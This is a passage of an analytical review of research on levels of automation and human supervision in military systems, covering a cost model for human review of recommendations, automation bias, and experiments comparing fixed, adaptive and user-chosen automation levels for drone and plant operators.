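Without review, the average cost per recommendation is e × Cw. With review, it is e(1 − d)Cw + (1 − e)f × Cm, because some wrong recommendations still get through and the reviewer also blocks some right ones. Ignoring delay, review pays when

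d / f > (1 − e)Cm / (e × Cw)

The left side measures how discerning the reviewer is. The right side is the threshold the reviewer has to beat:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Threshold if Cw = Cm | Threshold if Cw = 10 × Cm | Threshold if Cw = 100 × Cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 9.99 |

Suppose a reviewer rejects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 6, and acting wrongly does ten times as much harm as refusing wrongly. One unit of harm is Cm, the harm from one wrong refusal. At a 5 per cent error rate, 1,000 recommendations include 50 wrong ones. The reviewer stops 30 of them, preventing 300 units of harm, and blocks 95 right ones, causing 95 units. Review therefore prevents 205 more units than it causes. At a 1 per cent error rate, with the same rejection rates, the reviewer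 stops six wrong recommendations, preventing 60 units, and blocks 99 right ones, causing 99. Review now causes 39 more units than it prevents.

Boredom alone does not explain this reversal. A reviewer who approves half the recommendations unread halves both d and f, so the ratio stays at 6. This reduces the benefit or harm of review but does not turn one into the other. To turn the loss at 1 per cent into a gain, the reviewer has to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If a clearer display cut refusals of right recommendations from 10 to 5 per cent, the ratio would rise to 12 and review would again be beneficial. This is probably the best case for transparency, because a better system needs a more discerning reviewer, and reviewers cannot become more discerning without information to judge by.

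Anyone who doubts that a display can help this much can use the same figures to argue for automatic operation. If no reviewer reaches 9.9, the best policy by these figures is to have no reviewer. Delay strengthens that argument, because checking slows action on every recommendation the officer reviews, including the right ones.

A reviewer can also check only some of the tracks. Suppose that eight of the ten errors at the 1 per cent rate fall among the 100 tracks nearest a civilian air lane. The error rate there is 8 per cent and the threshold is 1.15, while the threshold for the other 900 tracks is about 45. The reviewer with a ratio of 6 falls between the two thresholds and should check only the tracks near the air lane. An officer can arrange this if the system allows a different level of automation for each class of track.

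Nobody knows with much confidence how often a system will err in war. An error rate of 1 per cent in trials may not hold there, because machine learning, as Endsley points out, does worse in situations unlike its training data. An enemy has good reason to create such situations.

### Prediction and judgement

The calculation needs values for Cw and Cm, which no sensor can supply. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as what an aircraft probably is. Judgement, in the paper's narrow economic sense, means deciding how much each outcome matters.

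When a display reads "hostile, 70 per cent", whether the officer should fire depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If shooting at a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as failing to shoot at an attacker, the officer should fire only above about 91 per cent confidence, and so should hold fire. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the officer should fire on the same evidence from the same software.

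A display that shows only "engage" hides from the officer how many wrong shots somebody has already decided are acceptable for each missed attacker. Showing the probability helps, but the officer also needs to know how heavily the software weighs each kind of error. Level 2 of the SAT model has room for such trade-offs, though a designer could easily fill it with sensor readings and leave the trade-offs out.

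In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes easier. How far a military can automate a task therefore depends on the quality of its data and how clear the judgements are. Logistics has plentiful data and settled aims. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data but require harder judgements, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command usually have thin data and disputed aims. Automation is dangerous when the goal is clearly defined but the data are poor, because a machine will pursue the goal using bad information and may hit the wrong people.

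A commander can sometimes make the judgement in advance by stating precisely which conditions call for which action. One decision then covers many cases, and authority moves towards the top. Working agreements and advance directives rely on this. When circumstances vary too much, people have to judge case by case, often at junior rank. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect those people to need access to the machine's predictions and the skill to assess the data behind them.

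Machine analysis and human decision are hard to separate in practice, and the line between them will become increasingly blurred, according to a commentary published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Software that picks three courses of action to show a commander has already applied some criteria for what matters. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, warn that commanders may end up supervising outputs they do not adequately understand. Their paper sets out an account of meaningful control that excludes pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why.

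Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders learn judgement by exercising it, and that habitual reliance on machine recommendations takes away the practice. They cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. In the calculation above, that would put d, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer refuses, at only 20 to 40 per cent. At a threshold of 9.9, the reviewer could then refuse no more than 2 to 4 per cent of correct recommendations. Their case for long-term erosion of judgement rests largely on Clausewitz's account of how commanders develop. If they are right, transparency is not enough to prevent that erosion, because an officer can spend years reading a machine's reasons without forming any of their own.

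### Explanations take time

An officer with 20 seconds to stop a launch has no time to study an explanation, so Chen and colleagues look for ways to present information that can be understood at a glance. In one design they describe, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. The user can see immediately why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much workload such displays add.

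The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of American experts, distinguishes display transparency, which shows what a system is doing now, from explainability, which gives the reasoning behind what it has done or recommended. The committee expects fast operations to depend mainly on display transparency, and explanations to help users understand the system better next time.

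Some researchers doubt that people can check a machine at all during fast combat, and would provide transparency through training, planning and later reviews instead. Armies already do this with human subordinates. Madison and colleagues describe the "back brief", in which a subordinate commander sets out a detailed plan, including routes, risks and timings, and the superior corrects it before the operation starts. A commander could review a machine's planned behaviour in a similar way. This can reduce the information the display has to show, but it cannot replace the display, because a back brief held the evening before cannot reveal a sensor that fails during the attack.

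### Explanations can persuade without informing

A convincing explanation may be worse than none. The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations raised trust, but warns that they can also lead people to over-rely on a system, even when they contain nothing new of substance. This is partly because people judge the speaker as well as the argument. A system that talks like an experienced pilot may get the trust due to a pilot, however good or bad its reasoning is. Endsley similarly argues that chatbots' use of natural language makes it harder to judge how trustworthy they are.

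An explanation that makes users accept everything more readily lowers both d and f in the calculation. It improves review only if it reduces refusals of right recommendations by a larger proportion than refusals of wrong ones. A designer who measures only trust or agreement won't see whether this has happened.

Several researchers reviewed by the National Academies committee want displays to include the raw data behind a system's assessment, so that users can check it and spot what the system has overlooked. Timing also matters, because people tend to anchor on a recommendation and then look for evidence that fits it. According to the Air Force report, software that criticises a plan after a person has made it works much better than software that recommends one beforehand. TNO's consent setting, which flags differences from the officer's own identification, has some of the same advantage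 if the officer has time to form a view first.

### Whether levels are the right unit

The claim that more autonomy requires more transparency assumes that autonomy comes in degrees. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by an advisory panel to the Pentagon, has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The panel had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions, then use the levels as development milestones. It thought Sheridan's scale was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment, and that readers had mistaken it for a ranking in which each vehicle had a single level and progress meant reaching the next.

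Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not form a consistent order and treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. They also say that the levels make simultaneous activities look like a sequence and give designers little guidance on what to build. The steps of the ten-level scale measure different things, which supports some of these criticisms.

These objections apply mainly to giving a whole ship or aircraft a single level of automation, and less to setting a level for one task at one time. The Defense Science Board itself wrote that a mission consists of changing functions, each of which can have its own division of work between person and machine. Three years later, the Air Force report kept the idea of levels but applied them to individual functions, with the levels expected to change with circumstances. The designs that let a commander set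 the level task by task are close to both of these approaches.

Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, and this criticism is harder to answer. An officer who automates identification has the new job of monitoring the identifications. Automation can also change the work of a whole organisation. The Defense Science Board found that as commanders asked for more and more coverage from uncrewed aircraft, it became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. A control that changes the level of automation also changes what people have to do and know, and its label may not describe those changes.

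Designers should ask what the person still has to do in each mode and what they need to see to do it. In consent mode, an officer needs the evidence for and against a particular shot. In veto mode, the officer needs an early alert and the strongest reason to stop, in a form that takes a second or two to read. Once a weapon fires automatically, nobody has time to use an explanation of an individual shot, so the commander instead needs to know whether conditions still resemble those in which the system was tested, and how to turn it off.

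## Experiments that compare fixed levels of automation

To find out whether people supervise a machine less well as it does more, researchers can have them do the same task at several fixed levels of automation. If other conditions stay the same and there are enough participants, any difference in results probably comes from the level. Results from such experiments show fairly consistently that more automation helps while everything works. They vary much more on what happens when something goes wrong, partly because researchers define failure differently.

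### One operator and four armed drones

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe an MIT simulation in which one person sent four armed drones against enemy air defences. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 19 targets, each with a short window for the attack. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their routes as new threats and orders came in. Some orders removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could destroy something that was now off limits. The experiment compared four levels:

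| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | The schedule as a table of times | The operator |
| Timeline (level 2) | The same schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Recommendation (level 4) | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and a suggested remedy | The operator |
| Veto mode (level 6) | The timeline, with a countdown of up to 30 seconds before each action | The software, unless the operator stopped it |

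Only 12 people took part, three at each level. Nine were serving US Air Force officers or members of a reserve officer training corps, and none had operated military drones. Each flew a quieter mission with seven changes of plan and a busier one with 13.

Drones spent the least time waiting for attention in veto mode. In the busier mission, veto mode also produced better overall scores than the recommendation level, though not reliably better than the manual or timeline levels.

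The poor result for the recommendation level surprised Mitchell and colleagues. When several drones were about to need attention at once, the software suggested asking to postpone one target's deadline. The chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline, so it was 86 per cent 15 minutes ahead and 12 per cent one minute ahead. Operators weren't told the formula, but they knew that early requests were more likely to succeed. Even so, they often kept asking until the last moment, and tried to perfect the whole schedule while drones already at their targets waited for orders. Mitchell and colleagues blame the software's highlighting, which drew attention to distant problems. They also say that the result may be specific to their design, so it is weak evidence against recommendations in general.

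The data hardly support the warning in the paper's summary that operators in veto mode destroyed more wrong targets. Operators made eight such errors in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier missions, and operators at the manual level made the most. The test for a difference between levels gave a p-value of 0.878, so differences at least this large would turn up about 88 per cent of the time if the level had no effect. With three people at each level, the experiment could not show whether veto mode makes a wrong shot more likely.

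In veto mode, operators correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, even though that took more steps. A designer who relies on a veto button as the main safeguard may therefore have misjudged how people will intervene.

Observers rated situation awareness highest in veto mode, but the rating depended partly on how long drones loitered at targets because the operator had not noticed them. In veto mode the software fired by itself, so drones had fewer chances to loiter even if the operator knew little. The researchers also questioned operators during the missions, but dropped the answers because they did not match the observers' ratings. Operators in veto mode answered messages about as slowly as those at the manual level, which suggests that they had no more attention to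 spare.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute 63 per cent of the drones' waiting time in the quieter missions, and 72 per cent in the busier ones, to operators not realising that a drone needed them. They conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however capable the vehicles are. The percentages may be too high, because the researchers counted a delay as unnoticed whenever the operator was neither dealing with that drone nor about to turn to it from another.

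The experiment left out consent mode because Mitchell and colleagues considered it similar to veto mode, which is a serious gap where weapons are involved. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments by Ruff and colleagues that did compare the two modes. With up to four drones, consent mode gave better performance, better ratings of situation awareness and more trust. But the paper also describes a study by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators could accept, reject or replace the plans that armed drones proposed. Because the plans were usually right, operators got into the habit of accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more things that were not targets.

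### RoboLeader and the convoy

With three people at each level, one unusually good or bad operator can change the result. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) avoided much of this problem by having each participant work at all three levels, in varying order. Its 30 participants were recruited around Orlando.

In this US Army Research Laboratory simulation, the participant commanded a crewed vehicle travelling through a town with an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. The participant had to keep the three the right distance apart, change the route when a threat or obstacle appeared, and watch camera pictures for armed civilians. A software agent called RoboLeader gave no help at the manual level, managed the spacing at the middle level, and also proposed new routes at the highest level. RoboLeader changed a route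 only after the participant approved, so route changes were in consent mode even at the highest level, which Wright and colleagues call "fully autonomous".

| Average result | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing automated, routes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
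| Self-rated workload | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Workload fell at each step, but almost all the gain in detection came from automating the spacing. The differences in awareness and false alarms were not statistically significant overall.

RoboLeader did not look for threats, so the detection figures show what people did with the attention it freed, not how well they supervised it. An officer who automates the identification of airliners to concentrate on unknown aircraft hopes for the same kind of benefit. The experiment gives some support to that hope, but it does not show whether the officer would notice a mislabelled airliner.

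The averages also combine people who responded differently to automation. Wright and colleagues tested participants' spatial orientation and split them into higher- and lower-scoring halves. The lower-scoring half detected more threats with each increase in automation. The higher-scoring half did best at the middle level, then dropped to about the same performance as the lower-scoring half at the highest level. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled operators lost interest when RoboLeader took over too much of the work.

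That may be right, but the evidence is weak. A second test of spatial ability, in which people compare drawings of rotated cubes, showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked at attention control and video-game experience, and checking more traits in groups of about 15 people makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance.

Scores on the same orientation test showed more clearly who gained from help. At the manual level, the higher-scoring half answered 84 per cent of the awareness questions correctly and the lower-scoring half 57 per cent. With RoboLeader's help, the lower-scoring half nearly caught up. If military operators vary in the same way, a fixed level chosen for the average operator will give some too little help and possibly others too much.

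### Eighteen experiments pooled

Combining experiments is one way to overcome small samples. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested Wickens's "lumberjack" hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

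The 18 experiments covered tasks from flying to process control and used different measures, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later stage of the task. They also ranked the systems on each outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if an outcome rises with every step in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

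The average for routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. The average for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over was −0.34 across nine. Situation awareness averaged −0.29. Self-rated workload averaged −0.24, but results varied. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

The researchers then looked at six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over from failed automation is a serious concern. They also doubted the common advice that a medium level of automation is best, because they found no level up to which automation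 brought benefits without drawbacks.

Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. It could be −1 whether people took two seconds longer to recover or most of them never recovered.

Another limitation, which matters more for weapons, is that "failure performance" in the meta-analysis means how well people work by hand after the automation has stopped. It doesn't cover cases where the automation keeps running but is wrong, such as when software labels an airliner hostile and the officer believes it. The researchers counted errors of that kind, which come from automation bias, as signs of poor situation awareness. The average for situation awareness is weaker than the average for failure performance, and it mixes these errors with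 questionnaire answers. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about how crews perform when a system stops working than about how they perform when it gives them wrong information.

### The nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that these findings apply to expert work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In one of these, more automation clearly helped airline pilots with routine work. It made no consistent difference to air traffic controllers or to military personnel in a drone study, and in another drone study it made routine performance worse. None of the three that measured situation awareness found any relation between it and automation.

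Because the meta-analysis treated non-significant differences as ties, an experiment can score zero either because there is no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one. The zeros from these four experiments therefore do not show whether the trade-off holds for professionals.

In the conference slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalyse four earlier studies run in nuclear power plant simulators. In one, from 1998, the researchers tried to measure how automated each of six realistic scenarios was. They counted and timed the actions of automatic devices, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual work. Depending on the formula, almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to assign a single level of automation to a whole plant or ship.

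In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases, which experts then examined. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected decline in performance did not occur. The study did not compare this highly automated plant with a less automated one, so it cannot show whether operators would have lost track less often with less automation.

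*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) takes its main evidence from an experiment on computerised procedures that guided licensed crews through tests of a plant's pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. The crews reportedly had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

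Three of the meta-analysis's researchers answered with a colleague. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raise five objections:

- The failures occurred in the plant, for example when a valve did not close. The procedure software went on working.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important, which operators may know from training, and did not ask what the readings were at that moment.
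- When the crews rated their own difficulties with being out of the loop, their answers did support the trade-off.
- Eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference in handling failures.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures.

The most serious objection is that the fault in the nuclear experiment was in a valve, while the software kept working. If working software helps people deal with faults, more of it should help when a fault occurs. A naval equivalent would be an aircraft that suddenly turns to attack while the identification software is working properly. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the software itself, which the experiment did not test. The experiment still shows that licensed crews can work with a good deal of automation and handle trouble elsewhere without any obvious loss. This is useful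 to know because most trouble does not start in the software.

The crews' own ratings are harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning list them in their slides as support for the lumberjack effect, but give more weight to measured performance, which did not decline. Operators may notice they are losing awareness of the situation before their performance suffers. But people judge their own awareness poorly, so the crews may instead have felt a loss that had no practical effect.

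Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and say that how far the effect applies there remains open. That seems the fairest reading of the dispute. The trade-off has reasonable support for simple laboratory tasks, but nobody has yet shown convincingly whether it holds for trained crews.

Findings from other research on demanding work are also mixed. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in a complex control task fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level. They thought a middle level might provide much of the benefit at lower cost. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find partly automated cars leave drivers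 with an unsuitable mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Short sessions and rare failures

The MIT participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then flew for an hour. RoboLeader's users had about an hour of training and an hour and a half of testing. A missile crew may use the same system for years, and could become better or worse at checking the software over that time. Mitchell and colleagues say that more training could change their results significantly, and they recommend repeating the experiment with experts.

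Rare errors are difficult to study in short experiments. Suppose that software makes one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and that each participant sees 100 in a session. Each participant would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, and 30 participants would see about three in total. To measure how people respond, an experimenter has to plant mistakes far more often. Participants then learn to expect them, so the experiment may overestimate how well a crew would catch the software's first mistake in six months.

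Real danger could change the results in either direction. An officer who might kill a planeload of passengers has a much stronger reason to check than a volunteer competing for the $50 prize that the MIT team offered. But an officer who thinks the ship is about to be hit may be more willing to trust the machine.

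## Experiments on who should change the level

In the experiments on fixed levels, nobody could change the level once a session had started. When an officer controls the level, it can vary, and a person decides when it does. Many experiments test only one of these changes. If people do better when software varies the level than when it stays fixed, that is evidence for varying the level, but not for putting the user in charge of it. Few studies have compared user control directly with machine control, and their findings on the drawbacks of user control conflict.

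### Capture the flag

Much of the early evidence for delegation comes from RoboFlag, a computer game in which one person's robots try to capture the flag of an opposing team of equal size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with up to eight robots a side. Depending on the interface, participants could steer robots from point to point, call plays such as patrolling a border, or do both.

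In the first experiment, participants with the delegation interface succeeded more often and finished sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants performed better when they could mix plays with manual steering, but their workload rose slightly.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. They differed in how general an order could be (a destination, a play, or a "superplay" that covered several robots) and in how many robots it could address (one, all, or any group the user selected). Participants did better on the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

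Furukawa, a member of the team, suggests in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* that choosing among so many options took too much effort when there were eight robots to manage. Participants did rate their workload higher with eight. Furukawa also built a computer model of the operator and ran it 1,000 times for each interface. The modelled workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. But Furukawa built the model on the assumptions that people take longer to decide with more options and have to intervene more often with eight robots than with four. The results follow largely from those assumptions, so they show that the explanation is coherent but add little evidence that it is true.

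RoboFlag supports giving users a choice of how to control their robots, but it compared flexible interfaces only with restricted ones, not with software that made the choice. The benefit also disappeared at the higher load, when a commander would most want it. The National Academies committee cites later experiments in which plays reduced workload, and others in which plays helped even in situations their designers had not planned for. The committee lists the effect of plays on situation awareness as an open question, because a user running several plays may be less likely to notice when one needs attention.

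### When software changes the level

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment that seems to strongly support adaptive automation. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each carried out twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions with a drone and a ground vehicle. In every mission they had to identify 20 targets, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, answer to their own radio call sign, and press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved. They also answered questions about the situation as they worked.

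In the manual condition, participants identified every target themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes.

| Average result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
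| Awareness questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between static and adaptive automation were statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage of adaptive automation to giving people help only when they need it.

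Better targeting of help can hardly explain the difference in scores between the adaptive and static conditions. In an earlier trial without automation, participants had noticed between 9 and 44 per cent of map changes, depending on the circumstances, so almost anyone would fall below a threshold of 50 per cent. The software took over in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition. In the more demanding missions it took over for every participant, at the same moment as in the static condition. The two conditions were therefore nearly identical, yet their scores for map changes differ by 15 percentage points. The gap may be due to chance, or participants may have behaved differently because they knew or guessed which condition they were in.

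The experiment shows that taking one task away from busy people leaves them more attention for the others. It provides no evidence about user control, because participants could not choose when the software took over.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a longer series of experiments on a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarise them in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. In one experiment, software raised or lowered the level of automation for analysing images according to how well the participant was doing on five types of task. Participants did better on the images and on other tasks than they did with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive system.

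However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that this is because a high level of automation itself improves performance, which made it harder to meet the threshold for lowering the level. The software scored the person and the automation together, so it tended to leave people at the levels where complacency is most likely. The researchers then made it easier for the software to lower the level. Participants still performed better on the images than with a fixed level, and they spent more time at lower levels.

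Another possibility is that any change of level makes people pay more attention, whatever triggers it. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 participants in two groups. The level depended on performance in one group, while in the other it changed after set periods, about as often as it had in an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

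That result only weakly supports the idea that change itself produces the benefit. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither group worked at a fixed level, so the comparison cannot show whether either group benefited. The performance-triggered group also had significantly more changes of level than the other group. Ruff and colleagues recommend a "yoked" design, which would pair participants and give one of them the exact sequence of changes that the other's performance had produced.

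A yoked design would be useful for testing user control. One participant would choose the automation levels, and a partner would get the same levels at the same times without choosing them. Any difference between the two would then come from choosing the levels.

### User control against machine control

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) used the Air Force simulator to compare user control with performance-triggered changes, and every participant worked under both. With user control, participants could change the level for image analysis at any time in a window on the screen. Kidwell and colleagues found that user control raised workload but improved change detection and made participants more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun describe the gain in change detection as slight and add that participants took slightly longer over the images.

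Change detection was a separate task, and participants could not alter its level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun think setting levels may keep people engaged and so more alert to the unexpected. If so, some of the effort of choosing is worthwhile. But participants may have chosen different levels from those the software would have given them. Someone who does more of the image analysis by hand will be slower at it and may be more alert, whoever set the level. These explanations are hard to separate without yoked pairs.

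Sauer and colleagues (2012) ran a longer comparison with 36 participants. The participants trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise meant to cause stress. Software changed the level for two of the groups, in response to events for one and to the participant's performance for the other. Participants in the third group changed the level themselves.

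No group had a clear advantage in performance, but with 36 people divided into three groups, only a large difference would have been easy to detect. However, participants who controlled the level of automation managed the system more actively and reported more confidence. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

User control added to workload in the drone experiment, but in the industrial one it was less of a strain than performance-triggered changes. The type of work may explain this. An operator with several drones always has other tasks waiting, so choosing a level delays one of them. Someone running an automated plant has more spare time, and may mind more that the system is monitoring their performance. An officer's job can resemble either, depending on whether the ship is on patrol or under attack.

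### People choose different levels

In Kidwell's experiment, the most extraverted participants chose veto mode for image analysis, and less extraverted participants chose consent mode. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong. If officers behave the same way, whether a system needs approval before it acts could depend partly on who is on watch. The upper bounds in TNO's working agreements would limit that effect.

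Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, looked at attentional control, the ability to focus attention and to shift it between tasks. They tested 303 psychology students and selected 18 from the lowest-scoring quarter and 18 from the highest. The participants had to tell briefly displayed lines from slightly longer ones, and short tones from longer tones. Software that was right 90 per cent of the time could help them in several ways:

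- At the lowest level, participants worked alone.
- At the next, they answered first, then saw the software's answer and could change their own.
- A shared level used this arrangement for one side of the screen or headphones, and veto mode for the other.
- At the highest level they could choose, the software answered and they had three seconds to veto it.

Participants with poor attentional control spent 44 per cent of their time in veto mode and 14 per cent working alone, compared with 29 and 30 per cent for those with good attentional control. The paper's summary says that attentional control was "inversely proportional" to the preferred level, but the statistical test for an overall link was far from significant. The initial testing provides better evidence for a link. When students said how much computer help they would want in an imaginary task, those with poor attentional control wanted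 67.5 per cent on average and those with good control wanted 61.5 per cent, a small but significant difference.

Task load had a clearer effect. Participants used veto mode 41 per cent of the time when they were responsible for both lines and tones, and 30 per cent when responsible for only one. This is modest evidence that people turn to automation when they have more to do, as the designers of adaptable systems hope.

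They may not choose well, though. In a second experiment, another 32 students did the same tasks at a fixed level, half answering first and half in veto mode. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better when they had no choice. They measured performance with d′, a signal detection score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling targets from other signals. The students who could choose averaged about 1.65 across lines and tones, compared with 1.77 for those who had to answer first and 2.27 for those fixed in veto mode.

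The veto group, for whom the software supplied an answer by default, therefore accounts for most of the advantage. The students who could choose used that mode only about a third of the time. Their average also includes answers from before they saw the software's advice, which makes the comparison less fair. The results suggest that many participants chose too low a level for this task, but they do not show that having a choice is itself harmful.

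Even the veto group seems on average to have done more harm than good by overruling the software. The group's d′ was 2.27, but software that correctly classifies 90 per cent of targets and 90 per cent of other signals has a d′ of about 2.56. This calculation supports Thropp and colleagues' warning to designers that the control people want may differ from the control they need. However, the software's reliability in the laboratory was high and constant, whereas a veto on a weapon is mainly a safeguard for when the software performs much worse than it did in testing.

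### The cost of mixed levels

Two of the Air Force experiments suggest that mixing levels across tasks, as TNO's design allows, worsens performance. Participants first assigned new photographic targets to drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. The researchers set a high or low level of automation for each step. Participants finished both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a follow-up with more and harder work, they also performed better on several tasks when the levels matched.

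Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode confusion and warn that fine adjustments of level within a mission could cancel the benefit of automation. Participants in Thropp and colleagues' first experiment also seem to have disliked mixtures, since they spent very little time at the shared level, where the left and right sides worked differently.

This is a serious problem for adaptable automation, because much of its appeal is that levels can be set task by task. An officer who chose the mixture of levels may remember it better than a participant who was assigned one by a researcher. But the officer may change it several times in an hour, and a colleague taking over the watch would have to learn it from the display.

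### The cases for and against user control

Gloria Calhoun, who worked on many of the Air Force experiments, argued for adaptable over adaptive automation in a 2022 review. According to the National Academies report, she found that direct comparisons generally favour user control on workload, performance and preference, but noted that few such comparisons exist. One reason to expect this result, according to the committee, is that people who choose a change can anticipate and prepare for it.

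The experiments by Kidwell and Sauer only partly fit Calhoun's summary. Kidwell and colleagues found higher workload with user control, and Sauer and colleagues found no clear gain in performance. Both found greater confidence, but that is a doubtful benefit on its own because people judge their own awareness poorly.

The best argument against user control is that the user may be unable to exercise it. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army aeromedical review, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) also object that choosing a level is itself a task. They see more promise in systems that monitor the pilot's heart, brain activity and eye movements, along with the phase of flight, and adjust the level accordingly. They argue that automation able to take over quickly from an incapacitated pilot would probably save lives and aircraft.

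Some US fighter aircraft have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes the controls without waiting for the pilot's decision when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A pilot seconds from impact should not have to select a level of automation. The National Academies committee notes that people credit the system with saving several lives, although it may also encourage complacency.

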